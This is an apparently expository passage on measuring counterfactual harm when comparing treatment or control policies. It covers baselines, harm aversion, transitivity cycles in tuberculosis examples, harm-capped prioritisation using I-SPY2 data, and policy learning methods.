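We can avoid both mistakes by comparing each person's whole return under the new policy with her whole return under the baseline. The harm rate is the share of people whose return is lower, and the harm value is the average shortfall. In the example with two groups, whole-trajectory harm has a rate of 40% and a value of 1.6. Both are zero for the operation.

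Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, use a comparison of this kind to train controllers for simulated vehicles, including a rover on a track where the road friction is uncertain. They assume that a default policy for avoiding danger, such as braking, is available. They restart the simulation from each state the rover reaches, with the default policy in control and the same friction, and compare the worst breach of the safety limits in the rest of each run. The harm is the amount by which the learned policy's worst breach exceeds the default's, or zero if it doesn't.

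Harm is measured beyond the next step because a mistake may take several steps to show. A vehicle that enters a bend too fast breaks no safety limit at that moment, but it may leave the road later. If a crash is already unavoidable, the default policy crashes too, so only the extra damage the learned policy causes counts against it.

This method can count the same harm more than once. Suppose the default policy could have prevented a crash at any of the four steps before it became unavoidable. The comparison at each step then counts the crash as harm, so the sum includes it four times. Vaskov and colleagues allow either a sum or a maximum over time, and taking the maximum avoids the repetition. They also point out that replacing the size of the harm with a yes-or-no indicator turns the measure into a probability of harm.

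Vaskov and colleagues also considered requiring only that the learned policy breach the limits no more than the default on average. They rejected this because good results in some conditions could make up for bad ones in others. Comparing the two policies under the same friction prevents that, but it requires a simulator. In medicine, nobody can rerun a patient's illness under another protocol with the same chance events, so whole-trajectory harm would require an assumption about how her entire course under one policy relates to her course under the other. Step-by-step harm needs such an assumption for only one decision at a time, so it is easier to estimate, but it omits later losses.

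### Can a policy be safer than the baseline?

No policy can be safer than the baseline π0 on the measure of policy-relative harm that Li and colleagues define, although they suggest that starting from a baseline and taking this harm into account can give us a policy "safer than π0". An action does no harm compared with itself, so the baseline's total is zero, and no total can be lower because harm rates are never negative. A new policy can match the baseline if nobody loses from the change, but keeping the old policy is enough to minimise policy-relative harm.

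An analyst who forgot to correct the Gaussian formula for unchanged actions could miss this, because the baseline would score one half in every state and any policy with better average outcomes would appear safer.

The phrase makes sense if we measure both policies against a third action, such as no treatment. By that measure, the hospital that gives treatment 2 to everyone would become safer by switching to treatment 1. Li and colleagues compare policies this way in their analysis of HIV treatment, with one treatment as the fixed reference.

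We can't rely on this comparison alone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *Quantifying Harm* that if harm is measured against no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. It would score better than a hospital that gives treatment 2, even though 50 in 100 of its patients would die, compared with 20 in 100 at the other hospital.

Another way to make sense of the phrase is to require that the benefits of the change exceed a stated multiple of its harms. Richens and colleagues give harm extra weight through a number λ, which they call harm aversion. Taking the baseline as the reference, let B be the expected benefit of the new policy and H its expected harm. We then prefer the new policy if

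B > (1 + λ)H,

which is the same as requiring the average gain, B − H, to exceed λH. The baseline has B = H = 0, so a new policy can now do better than it. With λ = 0, the rule looks only at the average. With λ = 1, each unit of harm needs more than two units of benefit to make up for it.

Beckers and colleagues find the same rule in a dispute about precision medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the usual practice of treating whenever the average effect is positive, which corresponds to λ = 0. Mueller and Pearl want harm to count for more, and seem to have in mind a rule with λ above zero. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, the benefit is about 2.33 times the harm (49/21), so under the rule they should be treated if λ is below 1.33. For any λ above zero, the decision depends on H itself, which data can seldom determine.

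### Policies that randomise

The expression HR(x; π(x), π0(x)) assumes that each policy picks one action for people with features x. Many policies give only a probability for each action. Suppose a ward gives the sepsis drug to 70% of patients at random. The drug kills 17% of patients and saves 23%, as in the column for unrelated outcomes in the previous section. The ward then adopts a new policy that also gives the drug to 70% of patients at random.

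If a policy doesn't change but we draw each patient's old and new treatments independently, 21% of patients appear to move from no drug to the drug (0.3 × 0.7), and another 21% appear to move the other way. The harm rate is 17% in the first group and 23% in the second, where the harmed patients lose a drug that would have saved them. The policy therefore appears to harm about 8% of patients (0.21 × 17% + 0.21 × 23%).

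Scauda and colleagues avoid this by describing the change itself. A policy transition, κ(new | old, x), is the probability that someone with features x who gets the old action under the baseline will move to the new one. Its expected harm is the average of

h(Y(new) − Y(old)),

where h is zero whenever a person gains or stays the same. If h is the size of the loss, the result is the harm value. If h is 1 for any loss, the result is the harm rate. An unchanged policy leaves everyone on the same action, so the difference is zero and the expected harm is zero too.

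Knowing how many patients will get each treatment isn't enough to calculate the harm of a transition. Suppose the ward wants to raise the share on the drug from 70% to 80%. It could keep everyone who is already on the drug and give it to a third of the others, or it could ignore the old assignments and randomly reassign everyone.

| Out of 100 patients | Add a third of the untreated | Draw again for everybody |
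|---|---|---|
| Move onto the drug | 10 | 24 |
| Come off the drug | 0 | 14 |
| On the drug afterwards | 80 | 80 |
| Harmed by the change | 1.7 | 7.3 |

Both transitions lead to the same new policy and the same average survival, but drawing again harms about four times as many people because it needlessly moves patients back and forth.

For patients on long-term treatment, the old action is already recorded. For new patients, the ward would have to run its old lottery first and then apply the transition to the result. Scauda and colleagues also assume that, once we know x, neither the old nor the new treatment is related to a patient's potential outcomes. If doctors had given the drug to the patients most likely to benefit from it, the remaining patients who switch to it would face a higher risk of harm than this calculation gives.

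### Adding up the worst cases

The expected harm of a transition still depends on the coupling, which the data do not determine. Scauda and colleagues therefore calculate the largest expected harm that fits the known distribution of outcomes under each treatment, and cap it when they decide which groups to move.

For groups with different features, the worst cases add up. An assumption about how outcomes are related among mild cases doesn't restrict severe cases, so every group can be at its worst case at once. If the harm rate is at most 20% for 30% of patients and at most 40% for another 10%, the worst case for the population is 6% + 4% = 10%.

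Within a single group, several moves between treatments may not all reach their worst case together. Suppose half of all patients would survive on each of three drugs, A, B and C, and a third of patients take each one. The hospital moves everyone on A to B, everyone on B to C and everyone on C to A. Taken separately, each move could harm up to half of the patients who make it, which suggests a worst case of 50% overall.

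But each patient can lose from at most one of the three moves. A patient who would survive on A and die on B loses from the move from A to B. Whatever her outcome on C, she can't also lose from the move from B to C, because she would already die on B, or from the move from C to A, because she would survive on A. Since only a third of patients make any particular move, the true worst case is 33%.

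Adding separate worst cases can therefore overstate the policy's worst-case harm, but it never understates it. Scauda and colleagues show that the sum is exact when everyone with the same features who changes treatment moves to the same new treatment. The worst coupling for each old treatment then involves only that new treatment, and all the couplings can hold at once in a single population.

### How harm is spread across people

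Even if we knew each person's expected harm exactly, we might not want to add it up. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. Both policies harm one person in expectation, but many people find it worse to single out a victim. In another example, two policies each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, but one harms people at random and the other harms only members of a single poor community.

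Their account also measures harm to each person against a default level of well-being, rather than the reference action used so far. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when some alternative would have led to a better outcome. The size of the harm is the shortfall from the default or from the alternative, whichever is smaller. Suppose the customary tip is $20 but a diner has only $5 on her. If she leaves $5, she does the waiter no harm, because she could not have given more. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4.

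For the imaginary disease, this account gives treatment 1 a harm rate of 16%, the same as when treatment 2 is the reference action. Treatment 2 has a harm rate of 20%. It harms everyone who dies on it, because the allergic reaction kills them before the disease can. Treatment 2 is still more harmful than treatment 1, but by a smaller margin than when the reference is no treatment.

Beckers and colleagues adapt an idea from decision theory to account for how risk is spread. They replace each probability p with a weight w(p) before adding up. Suppose there are 1,000 people. Certain harm to one of them scores w(1) = 1, and a one-in-a-thousand risk to each of them scores 1,000 × w(0.001). If w enlarges small probabilities, so that w(0.001) is 0.002, the spread-out risk scores 2 and counts as worse than certain harm to one person. If w shrinks small probabilities to zero, the spread-out risk scores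 0.

So weights that match the dislike of singling someone out have to shrink small probabilities. Beckers and colleagues observe that people sometimes shrink small probabilities and sometimes inflate them. Drivers treat the risk of a fatal accident on an ordinary trip as zero. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans overestimated the danger of flying and drove instead, which led to more deaths.

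Basing policy on such weights is risky, though they may describe how people feel. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, about five will die, and a policy maker who rounds the risk down to zero will count none of those deaths. Results also depend on how finely an analyst divides the possible circumstances, because any event becomes negligible once it has been split into enough unlikely versions.

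To account for harm that falls on particular groups, Beckers and colleagues propose adding a fixed penalty to the total. The analyst lists the groups to protect in advance, and the penalty applies if the average harm in any of them exceeds the population average by more than a chosen threshold. In the example with 100,000 people, suppose the poor community has 5,000 members and each of the 1,000 victims loses one unit, so the population average is 0.01. If the victims are chosen at random, the community's average will also be about 0.01. If all the victims live there, its average is 0.2, which would trigger the penalty at a threshold of 0.05, for example.

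A listed group can be as small as one person, so the penalty can also count against policies that single out a victim. But the penalty is the same no matter how far a policy exceeds the threshold, or for how many groups it does so. If every available policy crosses the threshold for some group, they all receive the same penalty, and the policy with the least total harm ranks first, however unevenly that harm is distributed.

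## Does ranking by harm give a consistent order?

If treatment B is better than treatment A and C is better than B, we expect C to be better than A. Decision theorists call a ranking with this property transitive. If a hospital's ranking isn't transitive, the hospital could keep switching to the better of two treatments and end up back where it started. Sawant and Stensrud constructed an example in which this can happen to a hospital that counts how many patients gain and lose from each switch.

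### Three tuberculosis treatments

In the tuberculosis trial described earlier, strong antibiotics harmed between a third and a half of patients compared with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud add a second imaginary trial, which compares the strong antibiotics with weaker ones that cause no side effects. The table lists the outcomes from worst to best, with the share of patients who have each one.

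| Score | Outcome after a year | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death | 1/6 | | |
| 2 | Infection resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
| 3 | Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| 4 | Latent infection | 5/6 | | |
| 5 | Cured, with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| 6 | Cured, without side effects | | | 1/6 |

Suppose the hospital switches whenever at least as many patients would gain as would lose. No outcome occurs under more than one treatment, so every patient either gains or loses from a switch.

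The limits on each harm rate follow from the same reasoning as in the first trial. For example, weak antibiotics leave 5/6 of patients with a resistant infection. This is worse than their outcome without treatment, except for those who would have died (at most 1/6 of all patients), so the harm rate is between 2/3 and 5/6.

| Switch | Share who lose | Share who gain |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
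| Strong antibiotics to weak antibiotics | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| No treatment to weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

The hospital would accept the first two switches and end up using weak antibiotics. These harm at least two-thirds of its patients compared with no treatment, which is where it began. Under its rule, the hospital would then have to stop treating anybody.

The problem doesn't come from our ignorance of the coupling. Sawant and Stensrud also describe a population in which we know every patient's outcome on every treatment, and in which patients who do well on one treatment tend to do well on the others. With a misprint in the third group corrected, the scores are:

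| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If patients switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment, the patient in every row gains one point at two of the switches and loses two points at the other. At each switch, two-thirds of patients gain one point and one-third lose two. Every switch looks like an improvement if we compare the number of patients who gain with the number who lose, but the average score stays at 3.5.

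The count ignores how much each person gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud point out that switching to strong antibiotics saves some patients from death, while switching to weak ones spares some patients side effects, and the rule gives both gains the same weight. The rule also treats going from a latent infection to a resistant one as no worse than losing a cure.

### Ranking by average utility

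The obvious remedy is to give each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is, and compare averages. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) say that a treatment does interventionist harm if its expected utility is lower than the alternative's among patients who share the features that the doctor knows and can use. They chose the term because experiments can provide all the information needed to calculate it. The harm rates discussed so far measure counterfactual harm instead.

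Ranking by expected utility is always transitive, because each treatment gets a single number and numbers have a consistent order. The order depends on the utilities, however. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets, both of which respect the ranking of outcomes from death to a full cure:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Resistant to strong antibiotics | 3 | 1 |
| Resistant to weak antibiotics | 4 | 5 |
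| Latent infection | 5 | 8 |
| Cured, with side effects | 9 | 9 |
| Cured, without side effects | 10 | 10 |
| **Average with no treatment** | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| **Average with strong antibiotics** | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| **Average with weak antibiotics** | 5.0 | 5.8 |

With the first set of utilities, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst, because any remaining infection is much worse than a cure. This favours the drug that cures the most people. The second set reverses the order, because a latent infection is almost as good as a cure and the worst kind of resistance is almost as bad as death. This favours leaving patients untreated. Other utilities can produce any other order of the three treatments.

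So the hospital gets a consistent ranking only after deciding how bad a resistant infection is. Health economists have methods for this, such as quality-adjusted life years, but reasonable people could still disagree in ways the trials can't resolve.

### When can a cycle arise?

The objection doesn't apply to yes-or-no outcomes such as survival. For survival, benefit minus harm equals the difference in survival rates, so switching whenever benefit exceeds harm means choosing the treatment with the higher survival rate.

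With graded outcomes, counting each loss more heavily than each gain doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the hospital switches treatments only if the share of patients who gain is more than w times the share who lose. In the population with known outcomes, each switch in the cycle helps two patients for every one it harms, so the cycle remains for any w below 2. If w is 2 or more, the hospital never switches and keeps whichever treatment it already uses.

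A larger number of treatments can defeat a larger weight. With four treatments and four equal groups of patients, suppose the scores are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each switch, from A to B, B to C, C to D or D to A, helps three groups and harms one, so the cycle remains for any w below 3. The same pattern with n treatments gives a cycle for any w below n − 1.

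Using the harm value instead of the harm rate prevents the cycles that come from comparing the number of patients who benefit with the number harmed. Expected benefit minus the harm value is the change in average utility, so a hospital that requires benefit to exceed harm, or some larger multiple of it, switches policies only when the average rises. The average can't rise at every step and return to its starting point. A hospital can also use the harm rate as a penalty or a limit without creating cycles, provided it still requires a higher average. Li and colleagues' penalty on harmful decisions meets this condition if the hospital adopts a new policy only when the gain in average outcome exceeds the penalty.

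A limit on the harm rate can still be inconsistent in a different way. Suppose the hospital accepts harm rates up to 10% and makes two changes, one after the other, each of which harms 8% of patients and raises the average outcome. If the changes harm different patients and nothing makes up for their losses, 16% end up worse off than under the original policy. The hospital would have rejected the two changes as a single proposal.

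Measuring everything against one fixed baseline avoids cycles even if we use only harm rates. Each policy then has one harm rate, and we can put those in order. But the order depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Least harmful | Next | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | No treatment (0) | Strong (1/3 to 1/2) | Weak (2/3 to 5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Strong (0) | Weak (1/3 to 1/2) | No treatment (1/2 to 2/3) |
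| Weak antibiotics | Weak (0) | No treatment (1/6 to 1/3) | Strong (1/2 to 2/3) |

The inconsistency arises when the hospital always measures harm against the current standard of care, because each new treatment it adopts becomes the baseline for the next comparison. A hospital that expects to make several changes should also compare each proposal with the policy it started from.

### Should harm matter when the average improves?

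The tuberculosis example is part of a wider dispute about whether decisions should depend on counterfactual harm. Much of the dispute concerns survival, where there are no cycles. The central example, from *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022), is an imagined new drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive on the drug and 21% without it, with practically identical results for men and women. After approval, a survey finds that 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among women, it is 27% for those who take it and 70% for those who don't.

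Combining the survey with the trial, by the method described earlier for people's own choices, gives these survival rates:

| Group | Share of their sex | Survive on the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Men who refuse it | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0 |
| Women who refuse it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

These rates explain why, as stated earlier, the drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%, but save 28% of women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that a man has a serious decision to make.

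Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They argue from ordinary expected utility. A man we know nothing else about has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it. Learning that the drug saves 49 men in every 100 and kills 21 doesn't change either chance.

Sarvet and Stensrud argue more generally that if the outcome is death and policy makers limit counterfactual harm, more people will usually die. They also object that hardly any patient can ever find out whether the drug saved her or would have killed her, so nobody can directly observe whether a policy chosen to limit harm achieved its aim. And since data usually give only a range for the harm rate, the analyst also has to choose a rule for deciding within that range. That is a fair criticism, but ranking treatments by expected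 utility also requires a contestable choice, as the tuberculosis example shows.

"First, do no harm" does not clearly favour the counterfactual definition either. If trials show that two treatments are equally good on average, a doctor who prescribes either one meets the usual standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics in practice is therefore closer to the interventionist definition. US malpractice law seems to favour the counterfactual definition, because liability depends on whether the patient would have been all right "but for" the doctor's action. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if liability requires certainty, the patient must have been certain to survive without the treatment and certain to die with it. Each condition concerns the chance of survival under a single action.

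Another difficulty is the assumption that each patient has a fixed outcome under each action. Gelman and Mikhaeil's *Russian roulette* (2025), which Sawant and Stensrud cite, argues that potential outcomes need to be random when utilities depend on counterfactuals. On that view, a patient has a chance of surviving under each action, and there may be no fact about whether she would have lived under a different action. We can still ask whether a treatment lowers her chance of survival.

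### What Mueller and Pearl get right

According to Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Mueller and Pearl reject the idea, in a published commentary, that a rational decision maker could ignore counterfactuals. They compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they call "indispensable even in the analysis of real quantities". In their example, a drug has the same average effects for men and women, so someone who looked only at the averages would never discover that it kills men.

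The reply is that the averages do reveal the harm if we account for what each patient would choose. Among men who refuse the drug, taking it would lower survival from 70% to zero. Sarvet and Stensrud prove a general result for cases where the outcome is survival or death and we can properly combine a trial with a survey. In these cases, the data prove harm to some people exactly when the average effect is negative among those who choose the treatment or among those who refuse it. A doctor who knew what each man wanted could give the drug only to the men who chose it, and 70% of men would survive, compared with 49% if everybody took it.

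This answers the claim that only counterfactual reasoning could detect the harm. It doesn't cover graded outcomes, where a trial can prove harm even though the average is unchanged, as in the tuberculosis example. The doctor may also be unable to learn what a patient would choose, for example because the patient is unconscious. The patient's chance of survival is then 49% with the drug and 21% without it, and Dawid and Senn seem to be right that he should get the drug.

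But the harm rate is still useful to someone who decides by averages. If doctors could predict every patient's response, they would give the drug to everyone except those it would kill. Survival would then equal the rate with everyone treated plus the harm rate, which is 49% + 21% = 70% for men and still 49% for women. The harm rate is therefore the most that better targeting could add to survival compared with treating everyone. Mueller and Pearl use this to argue for looking for a marker, such as a gene or a side effect, that identifies the men the drug would kill. If a trial found the same average effect but no harm, such a marker could not raise survival above the rate with everyone treated.

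Mueller and Pearl also think that patients care about how an average comes about. Suppose 10% of patients die in each arm of a trial. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, everyone would want it in the first case, but people whose pain is bearable might refuse it in the second. A patient's chance of survival is 90% in either case, so on the expected-utility view her decision should be the same. Still, some people find it worse to die from a drug they chose to take than from a disease, and that preference is not irrational. Imposing it on other patients is harder to justify if more of them die as a result.

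Scauda and colleagues consider harm across the population rather than to the individual patient. They think it unrealistic to demand that a policy harm nobody, and ask instead who should get a treatment first if total harm must stay below some limit. If there isn't enough of the drug for everyone and nothing more is known about the patients, they consider it uncontroversial that women should come before men. But once we know what patients would choose, the men who want the drug should come first, because a dose given to one of them saves 0.7 lives on average and can't kill him, while a dose given to a woman saves about 0.28.

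## Who should be moved to a new treatment when total harm is capped?

Suppose a hospital accepts that changing its treatments will harm some patients, but sets a limit on how many. It then has to decide whom to move first. For one-off decisions, Scauda and colleagues state the problem like this:

maximise the average outcome after the change, subject to worst-case expected harm ≤ B.

B is the cap on total harm. Harm is relative to each patient's current treatment, and the worst case is the largest harm consistent with the data. For each group of patients, the hospital can move everyone, no one, or a random share to the new treatment.

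### Gain divided by worst-case harm

Someone packing a bag with a weight limit should start with the items worth most per kilo, which may not be the most valuable ones. The hospital's problem has the same form, with gain as the value and possible harm as the weight. For patients with the same features and the same current treatment,

priority score = average gain from moving ÷ worst-case harm from moving.

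The hospital moves groups from the highest score down until it reaches the cap, and moves a random share of the last group if there isn't room for all of it. No other plan does better. Suppose the hospital has moved patients with a score of 3 while patients with a score of 8 are waiting. Moving enough of the first group back to reduce harm by one unit loses three units of gain, but the hospital can then move patients from the second group until harm rises by one unit, which adds eight. A group that cannot be harmed by the move has an infinite score and goes first.

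For a yes-or-no outcome, the worst-case harm is the smaller of two numbers: the success rate on the current treatment and the failure rate on the new one. Scauda and colleagues give an example with three treatments, which we can call A, B and C, and two types of patient. B is best for type 1 and C is best for type 2. Suppose there are 600 patients, with 100 of each type on each treatment. Four groups are not yet on their best treatment:

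| Patients (100 in each row) | Succeed now | Succeed on best treatment | Gain | Harmed at most | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, on A | 15 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| Type 1, on C | 20 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 2.25 |
| Type 2, on A | 55 | 95 | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Type 2, on B | 65 | 95 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

Type 2 patients on A are moved first, even though type 1 patients on A have the most to gain. C fails for only 5% of type 2 patients, so moving them to C can harm at most 5% of them. Moving type 1 patients from A to B could harm up to 15% of them, because all 15% who now succeed on A might fail on B.

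If the cap allows 10 of the 600 patients to be worse off, a hospital that ranked groups by gain would reach the cap after moving two-thirds of the type 1 patients on A, and would get 33 more successes. A hospital that ranked them by score would move both groups of type 2 patients and get 70 more.

The order can change if we restrict the coupling by assuming that a patient's outcomes on different treatments have a correlation of zero or more. The worst-case harm then falls to the product of the two rates. The scores become 9.5, 6.4, 14.5 and 9.2, in the order of the table, so type 1 patients on A move up from third place to second.

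An obvious objection is that patients who already have a 55% chance of success go ahead of patients with a 15% chance. Scauda and colleagues compare their ranking with the philosopher John Rawls's argument that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Their ranking also gives some groups strict priority, but it protects the people who would lose from the change, who may not be the worst off now.

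In the example, a cap of 10 leaves 200 type 1 patients on poor treatments. Moving them would harm at most 35 patients and bring 95 more successes, even after subtracting everyone harmed. A hospital seems to have little reason to refuse that trade, but would need a much higher cap to make it.

### Moving straight to the best treatment

When total harm is capped, it usually makes no sense to move patients to a treatment that is only somewhat better than their current one, though a hospital limited by money might sensibly do so if that treatment were cheap. For type 2 patients on A, moving to B would gain 10 successes in 100 and could harm up to 35. Moving to C would gain 40 and could harm at most 5. With yes-or-no outcomes, the treatment with the highest success rate also has the lowest failure rate, so it offers the largest gain and the smallest worst-case harm. Scauda and colleagues call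 a direct move to the best treatment "leapfrogging".

For other outcomes, they prove that, without assumptions about the coupling, direct moves are best under two conditions. One is that a large change never counts as more harmful than the smaller changes that make it up combined. The harm rate and the harm value both satisfy this. Squared losses do not, because one loss of two units counts as four, while two losses of one unit count as two in total.

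The other condition is that the best treatment must stochastically dominate the others, which means that for any level of outcome, at least as many patients reach that level on the best treatment as on any other. A higher average is not enough, as their counterexample shows:

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average | Worst-case harm of moving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 for 70%, 2 for 30% | 0.6 | |
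| Middle | 1 for everyone | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Highest average | 0 for 40%, 2 for 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If the cap is 0.3, the hospital can move everyone to the middle treatment, or move half of its patients to the treatment with the highest average. The middle treatment is the better choice because it raises the overall average to 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the other option. The treatment with the highest average does not dominate the middle one, because only 60% of patients reach an outcome of 1 on it, while everyone does on the middle treatment.

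Dominance is a demanding condition for measured outcomes such as blood pressure. If outcomes are normally distributed, dominance requires patients with the same features to have the same spread of outcomes on every treatment. When that holds, and the same lower limit on the correlation ρ applies to every group, the priority score ranks groups by their gain in standard deviations. In that case ρ, which can't be tested, doesn't affect the order, but it still affects how many groups fit under the cap.

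With only two treatments there is no halfway move, so the ranking needs neither condition.

### The I-SPY2 breast cancer trial

Scauda and colleagues applied their scores to I-SPY2, a trial comparing many drugs given before breast cancer surgery. They used data on 987 patients in ten arms, including a shared control arm. Success meant no invasive cancer remained at surgery. They divided patients by whether their tumours had hormone receptors (HR) and the protein HER2; triple-negative tumours have neither.

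Applying the two formulas to the raw response rates gives these scores for three groups in the control arm:

| Subtype | Success on control | Success on best arm | Score, no assumption | Score, correlation zero or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative | 16 of 85 (19%) | 19 of 29 (66%) | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| HR-positive, HER2-positive | 3 of 19 (16%) | 18 of 35 (51%) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| HR-negative, HER2-positive | 5 of 12 (42%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 1.9 | 4.6 |

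Because the numbers are small, Scauda and colleagues sorted the groups into tiers. One group ranks above another only if its score is more than 70% likely to be higher. Triple-negative patients on control were alone in the top tier both when they ranked the groups by average gains and when they assumed a correlation of zero or more. When they assumed nothing about the coupling, the top tier had three groups, all on control. The paper prints one group's name twice, but the response rates suggest that the three are those in the table.

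So a decision maker who worries about the worst case might treat the two HER2-positive groups as equally urgent to move off the control treatment. The evidence for this is weak, because in simulations with groups as small as those in the trial, the method found only about half of the true top three or top six groups. I-SPY2 also changed patients' chances of getting each drug as results came in, and based those chances on finer tumour markers than these subtypes, so the raw success rates may differ from those a fair comparison would give. Scauda and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and warn against using it as clinical advice.

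### Penalties instead of caps

Richens and colleagues penalise harm instead of capping it. They subtract expected harm, multiplied by the harm aversion λ introduced earlier, from average utility, so moving a group is worthwhile if its gain divided by its harm exceeds λ. If both use worst-case harm, a penalty and a cap therefore move groups in the same order and differ only in where they stop. In the example with 600 patients, any λ between 3.3 and 6 leads to the same moves as a cap of 10.

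The difference matters when the population changes, because the decision about type 1 patients depends only on their own gain and harm under a penalty, but also on the number of type 2 patients who count toward the limit under a cap. If the hospital had no type 2 patients, the same cap would let it move 67 of the type 1 patients who are on A. A cap is easier to explain to the public because it is a number of people, though a penalty is easier to defend to an individual patient.

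In the aripiprazole study described earlier, Richens and colleagues looked for the best dose at several values of λ. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day without a penalty and 17.3 mg with λ = 100, which they consider suitable for medicine because benefits there should far exceed harms.

Lowering the dose slightly from the one with the best average effect loses almost no benefit, because the curve of effect against dose is flat at that point. If harm is still rising there, a small reduction in dose therefore reduces harm with little loss of benefit. This would be true of any drug with a smooth curve, but the amount of harm avoided depends on the model.

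Richens and colleagues also argue that adjusting ordinary objectives cannot make them safe. They call an action strictly harmful if another action does at least as well on average and causes less harm. They prove that any objective based only on the features, the action and the outcome will favour a strictly harmful action after some change in how outcomes arise, even if the decision maker learns the new conditions perfectly. The proof assumes that the outcome affects the person's utility enough and that there are at least two alternatives to the reference action.

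In the dose model, for instance, penalising variable outcomes usually leads to lower, less harmful doses. But if untreated patients' symptoms vary widely and the drug reduces that variation, the penalty leads to a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average effect.

An objective that penalizes harm itself never has this fault. But to calculate it, the decision maker needs a causal model of each person's outcome under every action, and data cannot confirm such a model. The proof that ordinary objectives can go wrong doesn't establish that anyone can calculate this better one.

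According to Scauda and colleagues, *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2024) deals with the unknown coupling by looking for policies that do best in the least favourable case. They say it values benefit and harm unequally and also considers capping harm and resources together. Jin and Egami add that there are bounds on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one.

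Judging a change by its worst possible result can favour whatever a hospital already does, even when hospitals have the same evidence and values. The sepsis drug saves a net 6 patients in 100 and kills between 0 and 25. Suppose each death it causes counts as two losses, so that λ = 1. For a hospital that does not use the drug, the worst result of starting is 6 − 25 = −19, so it should not start. For a hospital that already uses the drug, stopping is worst if the drug kills nobody, because the hospital would lose 6 more patients in 100 without preventing any deaths from the drug. It should therefore not stop.

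### Learning a capped policy from data

The calculations so far treat success rates as known. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning Under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, estimate them from records. Their method searches a set of policies for the one that has the highest estimated reward while keeping the estimated upper limit on harm below the cap. They usually assume that a person's two outcomes have a correlation of zero or more given her features, though a second version of the method does not. The assumption lowers the upper limit and makes it a smooth function, which is easier to compute with.

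They also show that a large average effect limits harm by itself. Write τ for the average effect in a group. The worst-case harm is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, and the smaller of two numbers can't exceed their average, so

worst-case harm ≤ (1 − τ)/2.

If a treatment raises a group's survival rate by τ = 0.9 (90 percentage points), it can harm at most 5% of the group. If survival with the treatment and survival without it have a correlation of zero or more across the group, the limit falls to (1 − τ)²/4, or 0.25%.

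To test the method, Li, Zheng and colleagues used people's features from a data set on home visits to infants (672 children) and another on job training (2,570 people). They simulated the outcomes because nobody knows which real people a treatment harmed. In the simulation, the treatment would have harmed 65 of the children and 252 of the trainees, and the policies were allowed to harm up to about a fifth of those people. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

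| | Home visits: net extra successes | Home visits: harmed (cap 13) | Job training: net extra successes | Job training: harmed (cap 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 158 | 19 | 584 | 114 |
| Cap, correlation zero or more | 84 | 10 | 237 | 43 |
| Cap, no assumption | 49 | 6 | 114 | 17 |

On average, both capped versions kept harm within the limit, but they also produced far fewer successes. In the home-visit data, the first capped version harmed about 9 fewer children and produced 74 fewer successes. In the job-training data, it harmed about 70 fewer people and produced almost 350 fewer successes. Part of the loss comes from being more cautious than the cap required, since harm stayed below the cap in every case.

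The worst results came from an objective that counts successes only among treated people. An advertiser might use this objective if it earns money from every customer who buys after seeing an advert, including those who would have bought anyway. Without a cap, treating people according to this objective harmed 64 of the 65 children and 251 of the 252 trainees, because successes among untreated people don't count.

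The assumption about correlation was true in these tests, because Li, Zheng and colleagues fixed each person's features and then drew her two outcomes independently, with zero correlation. The tests don't show what happens when the assumption is false, or when the models of the success rates are poor.

### Conformal policy learning

Jin and Egami designed a method whose cap holds no matter how poor those models are. It builds on conformal prediction, a family of methods whose guarantees come from ranking a new case among past ones. Their method applies to yes-or-no outcomes and measures harm relative to no treatment.

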